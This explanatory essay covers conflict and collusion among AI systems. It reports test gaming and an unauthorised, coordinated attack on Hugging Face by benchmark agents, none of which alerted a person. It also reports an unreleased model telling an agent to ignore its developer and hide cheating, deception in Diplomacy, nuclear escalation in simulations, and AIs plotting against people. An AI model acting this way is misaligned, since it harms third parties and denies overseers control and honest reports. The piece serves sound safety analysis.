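The trouble began with tasks that the agents couldn't do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, so they looked for ways to pass without solving their tasks. They soon worked out the right answers, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, although as far as the investigators know, OpenAI never ran one. Nearly all of the agents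 had the same weights, which may help explain why they made the same mistake.

One agent came to coordinate much of the work, although nobody had put it in charge. The agent that started the message board had a limited computing budget, and it gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted the work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active at the time joined it.

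### Sacrifices and promises

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters to look for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to "please honor commit", arguing that it had already lost its chance of passing and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent counted fairness as a reason to go ahead, and it apparently did.

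Whether a sacrifice like this makes sense depends on what the agent wants. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and an experiment would reduce this to zero but raise the chances of 1,000 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. On average, the group loses 0.05 passes and gains one. An agent that wants as many agents as possible to pass should volunteer, while one that cares only about its own score should refuse.

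The agents' behaviour fits each goal only partly. Many described what they were doing as altruistic and shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. But volunteers often thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. The agent that invented one type of experiment cancelled its own because it decided the information wasn't worth the risk to its task. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

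### Holds, vetoes and quarrels

The agents also made rules for sharing files and tools. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case a shared file vanished and its owner did not reply. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It looked at how another agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In another case, one agent asked permission to email a real researcher and dropped the plan when another vetoed it as manipulative.

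Nobody could enforce these rules, and they sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work even though it had asked everyone to hold off. It concluded that the culprit was reckless or malicious, and decided to restore its version and post a veto. An agent in a tenser situation could easily have mistaken such an accident for an attack.

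On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off something that agent hadn't wanted. Anyone could post under any name, so some agents started signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. A signature showed that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not that the holder was trustworthy. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

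Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few limited what they did for ethical reasons, and one refused to take part. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, treating the group as the authority.

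### How far training explains the cooperation

The incident is the best evidence so far that AI agents can organise themselves in large numbers without anyone asking them to. It is much weaker evidence about how agents with different goals would treat each other. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had little reason to compete, because one agent passing didn't stop another from passing. If only ten agents could have passed, sharing a discovery would have lowered an agent's own chance of passing, and the agents might have used the message board very differently.

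Training may also have taught the agents to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool. It later found that some agents had learned during training to use improvised channels even when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this habit. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that the internal model's training was meant to advance persistence and "multiagent collaboration". The agents may therefore have helped each other out of habit, without working out that it was in their interest.

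That makes it harder to predict what stronger agents would do. Agents that help whoever posts on a message board might also help a rival company's agents, which would make conflict less likely but manipulation easier. They could also lose this habit, since OpenAI now plans to train its agents to better resist manipulation through channels they can't verify.

The agents banded together without being prompted to, and their instructions allowed only the intended solution. But prompts still made a large difference. In later tests, OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. The agents in the incident had much lighter instructions and fewer safeguards.

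The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They often accepted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. The investigators couldn't rule out that the agents reading the transcripts had lied. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the accounts of motives. METR also discloses that some drafting decisions were affected by concern that other companies would be discouraged from inviting investigators, though the investigators stand by their conclusions.

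None of these agents is known to have had a goal that extended beyond its own run. But the project outlasted individual agents because they passed on their notes and new agents continued their work. A group of AIs could keep a project going for a long time even if each member ran only briefly.

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

Collusion can also develop between systems whose owners are rivals. In 2017 German petrol stations began to adopt software that sets prices using past prices, information about competitors and the weather. Where only two stations competed, their margins over the wholesale price rose by 28% after they adopted the software, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite.

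A station that cuts its price wins few customers if a rival's software responds to every cut within minutes, so both stations earn more by not undercutting each other. Programs can learn to keep prices high from experience, without exchanging messages and without their developers intending it.

This case involves real businesses and real money, unlike a laboratory game. But the evidence comes from comparing markets that researchers didn't control, so something else may explain part of the rise. The software was also far simpler than today's AI agents and only set prices. Still, the case suggests that AI systems with opposed interests can reach a kind of peace if they meet often and can respond to each other's moves, although here it came at drivers' expense.

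### Shared resources and broken alliances

Peace is harder to keep when everyone draws on the same limited supply. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every time. If each tries to take 12, 40 tonnes are left after the first month and 20 after the second, and the agents catch the last fish in the third. Each has then caught 32 tonnes, while four months at 10 tonnes would have given it 40. But an agent that expects the others to overfish has little reason to hold back.

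In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on three problems involving a shared resource: fishing in a lake, grazing animals on common land and limiting pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource going in only 54% of cases, as Hammond and colleagues report. The result fits older research on simpler learning agents, in which one agent's overuse often led the others to take more too. Newer language models may do better.

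The agents in this simulation run out of fish even though they would all do better if they showed restraint. This makes the simulation more relevant to costly conflict than a game that somebody has to lose. But the agents can't attack each other, and their failure differs from war because they can run out of fish without any of them wanting to harm another.

Models from different companies can behave very differently when they face the same choice repeatedly. In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros analysed nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did disastrously against hostile opponents. Claude adapted to its opponents.

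Agents that negotiate can also lie. In the board game Diplomacy, players make alliances that nothing forces them to keep. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues reported in 2022 that a system combining a language model with strategic reasoning could play at a human level. Research on such players has found impressive negotiating skill and a worrying tendency to deceive, according to *AI Arms and Influence*. But Diplomacy rewards well-timed betrayal, so lying in the game shows that an agent can deceive without showing that it would do so where honesty worked better.

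### Simulated wars

The experiments closest to war put language models in charge of countries. In an early one, in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI agents run eight invented nations. Hammond and colleagues report that all five models tested escalated to some degree, even from a neutral start. The agents built up arms in response to each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

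In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne used newer models and longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. The wins below exclude games in which a model played itself.

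| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, usually on a limited scale. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and the simulation randomly escalated that choice to represent an accident. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack.

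GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was cautious, and opponents learned that they could take advantage of this. When a deadline meant that it was about to lose for good, it escalated sharply, surprising rivals who had come to expect restraint, and it often won. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The result still suggests that an AI's restraint in an ordinary test is a poor guide to what it would do if it faced a final defeat.

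No model made a concession, although each could choose from eight ways to do so. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to yield. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The two sides also had no way to divide the territory by agreement, so the game, like Core War, could not test whether they would have chosen a deal.

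The prompts also encouraged aggression. They described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some told a player that its opportunity might not come again. Claude quoted that line when explaining why it had to press its advantage. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently with the same prompts, and that each played both sides. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show that the generally high level of aggression came from the models rather than from the game.

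### Asking for advice instead of playing to win

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models without giving them an opponent. They asked each model to advise a country in 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and repeated each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or conflict, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

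Part of the gap between this result and the nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games arises because the 95% counts whole games, each with many choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one. The reward for escalating, along with the other changes in models and scenarios, probably explains much of the remaining difference. An AI that gives cautious advice on a single question could therefore still be dangerous in a long confrontation.

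The answers were also unstable and matched across all five runs on only 43% of the prompts about escalation, even though only the order of the options changed between runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three of the models became more likely to recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons when the prompt also said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option.

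Other experiments have found larger effects from framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute between allies over Greenland. Prompts that primed the models to think in terms of coercion made all eight escalate more, while prompts that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

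If a few sentences can change how aggressive a model is, the people who write an agent's instructions have a lot of influence, for now, over whether it fights. Stronger agents with lasting goals might be harder to steer this way. They would also have something to lose, whereas the models in these simulations lost nothing when their countries lost. That could make the stronger agents more careful, or more desperate when they were about to be defeated.

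## What a war between AIs would mean for people, and what might prevent it

People could suffer badly in a war between AI systems without being on either side. Cyberattacks in human conflicts have already harmed bystanders. In June 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with malware called NotPetya. It spread around the world and crippled companies that had nothing to do with the conflict, such as the shipping firm Maersk. American officials put the total damage at about $10 billion.

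### Harm to people who are not fighting

Hospitals, banks and water companies rent computers in the same data centres that run AI systems, and everybody draws on the same power grid. If one AI cut the electricity to its rival's data centre, the surrounding area could lose power too. The data centre would probably have generators, but most nearby homes would not.

AIs that cared only about their own losses would ignore damage to people when deciding whether to fight. People could offer to pay both AIs to stay at peace, but then an AI could earn money by threatening to start a war.

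An AI that does care about people gives its rivals a reason to threaten them. Suppose A would give up 1,000 chips to save a city. B can then demand up to 1,000 chips for leaving the city alone, whereas the threat would be worthless if A didn't care. A could adopt a policy of never giving in, but B might not believe it until B had carried out a threat. (Surrogate goals would redirect such threats to harmless targets, if they worked.)

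Preparing for war could hurt people even if war never came. If AI systems used 3% of the world's electricity and doubled their use every year, after five years they would need 96% of what the world produces now. New power stations would help, but two AIs in an arms race would compete with people for land, materials and electricity, and neither could safely stop first.

For now, AIs depend on people to run power stations and chip factories, which gives them a reason to keep those people alive. This dependence also gives each AI a reason to attack the people its rival depends on. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, warns that if very powerful AI systems fail to reach agreement, the worst outcomes could include human extinction.

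### Whether rival AIs would keep each other in check

Rivalry between AIs might also protect people. James Madison defended the division of power in the American constitution on the grounds that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". An AI that tried to seize power would threaten other AIs as well as people, so the others would have a reason to watch it and report it, and they might notice things people would miss. If there were only one powerful AI, there would be nothing of comparable ability to stop it.

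The benefit depends on how different the AIs are. If three AIs each have a 20% chance of missing a plot, and the chances are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they share weights and blind spots, all three could still miss it 20% of the time.

An AI might join another AI's plot against people instead of reporting it. Suppose people control 60% of the world's computers, and A and B control 20% each. B proposes that they take people's share and split it, which would give each of them 50%. If A reports B instead, people give A all of B's computers, so A has 40%. If a failed plot would leave A with nothing, A should report B unless it thinks the plot has more than an 80% chance of success.

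AIs plotting against people would have to trust each other, though. Once A and B had taken over, either could attack the other, so the commitment problems that make war between AIs more likely also make alliances against people harder to form. Unfortunately, being able to verify each other's code and make binding promises would help AIs conspire as well as avoid war.

AI systems have already encouraged each other to evade human control. In September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six cases of misbehaviour, described in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. In one, during training, an unreleased model passed on instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions and hide its cheating. OpenAI stresses that these individual cases don't show how often such misbehaviour happens. The cases also involve one company's models,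 as did the attack on Hugging Face, in which no agent is known to have alerted a person. The German petrol stations are a closer parallel to collusion between rivals, because their pricing software served competing businesses.

Even if rival AIs did not collude, people would be safe only while the rivalry stayed peaceful. A war would probably harm people even if they stayed neutral, because the AIs would be fighting over computers and power supplies that people use. Neutral countries have sometimes escaped their neighbours' wars, as Switzerland did in both world wars, but Germany invaded neutral Belgium in 1914 to reach France. If one AI won outright, it would no longer have a rival to restrain it.

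Having several different AIs monitor each other makes sense while people control all of them and can reward the ones that report problems. The argument for this is much weaker when the AIs are independent and compete for power.

### What developers could agree on before deployment

Torges thinks that AIs could fight even if each did what its developers wanted. His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Torges thinks that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to reach a deal, because intelligence doesn't guarantee that two sides will agree on what is fair.

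Suppose one settlement gives A 7 and B 2, while another gives each 4. A insists on the first because its training taught it to prefer the larger total, and B insists on the second because its training taught it to prefer equal shares. Either settlement might be far better than war for both, but they won't agree unless one of them gives way. An AI could accept every offer it received, but then everyone would exploit it.

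AIs could also start from different assumptions, so that one makes a serious threat and the other takes it for a bluff. These differences could come from incidental details of training, such as the opponents each AI faced or the random numbers its weights started from.

Torges expects mismatches mainly between systems that different developers build separately. An AI that fails to reach agreements during training usually earns less reward, so it learns to deal with the kinds of partners it trains with. It may not meet another company's AI until both are in use.

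Something similar may happen with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The average offer among Western university students is usually 42% to 48%. Across fifteen small-scale societies, it ranged from 25% to 57%. Studies in which people from different cultures play each other mostly find less cooperation, but Torges considers this weak evidence, because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

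Developers may not be able to leave the problem to more capable AIs. Any shared rule for dividing things will favour one side, so the AIs would first have to bargain over the rule, and they could fail at that for the same reasons. Torges grants that reasonable AIs might work out principles they could all accept, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such AIs.

Today's developers have an advantage in that they don't know which arrangement would favour them. They therefore have less to argue about, and they can all see the value of avoiding a catastrophe. Torges suggests two things they could do:

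- They could make their systems compatible, for example by agreeing on similar rewards and training environments or on common guidelines for high-stakes negotiations.
- They could build one system together, which would leave no separate AIs to bargain with each other.

Torges tentatively prefers a joint system, partly because a developer would find it harder to back out. But merging two teams is expensive, competition law might forbid it, and rival governments would be reluctant to share a project. Torges knows of no case in which organisations merged to solve a coordination problem like this one; they usually agree on standards instead. A joint system would also remove the rivals that might keep a dangerous AI in check.

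Agreeing to build compatible systems would be easier, but a close race could still prevent it. Each developer might settle on a design before seeing the other's. If they released one version after another, each might tolerate some failures in the hope that the other would adapt. Coordination looks nearly certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, and then the leader may be able to dominate anyway. Even identical training can produce incompatible AIs, because their starting weights differ.

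A more modest proposal is to test AIs from different companies against each other before release. Researchers already do this in simple games, so it would not require a merger or a detailed treaty. But later developers would have to adapt to whichever AI came first, which would give each company another reason to hurry.

### Identifying agents and controlling their computers

Once AI agents are in use, people need to know who runs each one. Operators could register a cryptographic key for each agent, and websites could refuse requests not signed with a registered key. This would make it easier to recognise honest agents and hold their operators responsible. It would be less useful for identifying attackers, because they would leave their work unsigned or sign it with a stolen key to frame a rival.

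Controlling access to computers could be more effective. Internet providers can quarantine infected household devices, but even a huge botnet of TV boxes would have far too little computing power for an AI to fight a large war. Most powerful chips are in data centres whose owners can check their customers and cut them off. OpenAI introduced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", in November 2026, according to its *Safety* news page.

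Such a switch is useful only if the AI can't disable it and someone is willing to use it. An owner might hesitate to turn off their AI during a fight if the rival AI would keep running.

### How AI companies' policies treat replication

AI companies have published policies listing which model abilities require stronger safeguards. The two leading American developers both used to include self-replication, but neither does now.

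Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made abilities related to autonomous replication a trigger for stricter protections against misuse and theft. In October 2024 the company replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not automatically have to apply them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company made the change because it had concluded that replication at the levels it first considered did not require the stricter protections. It had set the original threshold to have one in place while it learned more about the threats.

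Anthropic's changelog explains this change in only a few sentences and doesn't cover what changed the company's mind. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in claiming that the company did not explain the change.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Replication appeared only as an example of another ability that might deserve similar attention. The July 2026 version has no threshold for replication. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover AI systems in a position to commit catastrophic sabotage and AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research.

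Anthropic has also made some of its safeguards conditional. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. For example, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that at the sabotage threshold, the company commits on its own to describing its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. The industry-wide recommendation is that developers go further and make a strong argument that their AI won't carry out such sabotage.

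In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication from the "Tracked Categories" of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to the "Research Categories". A model with dangerous abilities in a tracked category needs safeguards before release, while research categories are ones the company studies further. Replication had been part of a tracked category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked category but said its account of how replication could cause severe harm was not yet mature enough.

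For OpenAI to make a risk a tracked category, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says replication could become a tracked category as research advances. Replication should be easier to measure now than in 2025, because Air and colleagues have tested the whole process from break-in to working copy.

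The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is doomed to fail, especially with autonomous replication. OpenAI's approach makes some sense, because a company can't test for a danger it can't define. But part of the danger of replication is that a copy outside anyone's control could do things nobody predicted, and by then it would be too late to add a safeguard.

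OpenAI's rules on hacking fill part of the gap, since an agent that breaks into other people's computers to copy itself is also a cybersecurity risk. One of the two ways a model can reach the first hacking threshold is by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The test machines that Air and colleagues used were much easier to break into, so a model might be able to replicate across badly protected computers before it reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers loss of control, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's controls.

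In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an upcoming system called Astra had come close to a critical threshold for hacking, and that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

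Anthropic's thresholds and OpenAI's categories don't cover how a company's AI would bargain with a rival company's AI, so a model could pass every test in both policies and still be likely to end up in a war. The tests between companies that Torges proposes would address that risk more directly than a threshold for replication.

### Giving AIs rights to trade and make contracts

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people could make peace with AIs more attractive by giving them some legal rights. In their basic model, people and an AI each decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one does, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both do, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

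Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make contracts that courts enforce. Each side could then gain from trading with the other, and would lose those gains if it attacked. Suppose trade brings each side another 300 a year for as long as peace lasts, and each values next year's income at 0.9 times this year's. The trade is then worth 3,000 to each side, which raises the value of peace to 6,000, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Each side should now hold back if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack.

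The same courts could help deter AIs from attacking each other. In the earlier sabotage game, an AI got 3 if it attacked a peaceful rival and 2 if both held back. Suppose both AIs first deposit assets worth 1.5 with a court, and an attacker loses its deposit. Each AI then does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Against a peaceful rival, it gets 2 by holding back and 1.5 by attacking. Against a rival that attacks, it gets −1 by holding back and −1.5 by hitting back.

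People might soon have little to trade. If robots and other AIs took over most of the work, and the gains from trade fell below 200 a year, an AI would again benefit from attacking a peaceful partner. Property rights would also let AIs accumulate wealth and power, perhaps until no court could enforce a judgment against them. People would then face a commitment problem, because the AIs could promise to respect human property but might later have no reason to keep the promise.

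Enforcing a contract also requires a court to determine who owes what. If an AI borrows money and then makes a thousand copies of itself, courts would have to decide whether the copies share the debt and whether deleting the original cancels it. Legal rights could make a dangerous AI harder to switch off, particularly if it could sue to stop its owner.

Goldstein also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, which would raise a similar difficulty, since an AI could copy itself to gain votes. Goldstein's other proposals include designing AIs to be more like people, limiting how much their abilities improve, and measuring those abilities better. Better measurement looks the least risky of these, because it would reduce the uncertainty about strength that can cause wars without giving AIs new powers.

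### Rules between governments

Governments have discussed rules on autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and a formal group of government experts has met there since 2017. Many countries want a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia have resisted one.

Such rules would govern how states use weapons, so they would affect a war between AIs only indirectly. If they led armies to build weapons that could not fire without a person's physical approval, an AI that took control of the software still could not fire them. A written promise to keep people in charge would not stop that AI, and neither measure would prevent AIs from sabotaging each other's computers. The rules might do more to prevent an accidental war between states because, as Torges notes, autonomous weapons could interact catastrophically even if no bargaining had failed.

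Limits on AI that improves itself are more relevant, because a sudden jump in one side's power gives the other a reason to attack first. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan to slow AI development. The Business Times reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed it, partly out of concern that AI systems could improve on their own and escape human control. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have argued for continuing to develop AI quickly, and President Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence.

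A slowdown could help AIs avoid war even if it did not change which side ended up stronger. In the earlier example of a preventive war, A attacked because its chance of winning was about to drop suddenly. If the same drop happened gradually, B could offer A enough to keep the peace. But the slowdown would have to apply to every leading developer, and others would need some way to check that it did. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but a discovery that makes an AI much more capable on the same chips would be easy to hide, and it could cause the sort of sudden jump that the slowdown was meant to prevent.
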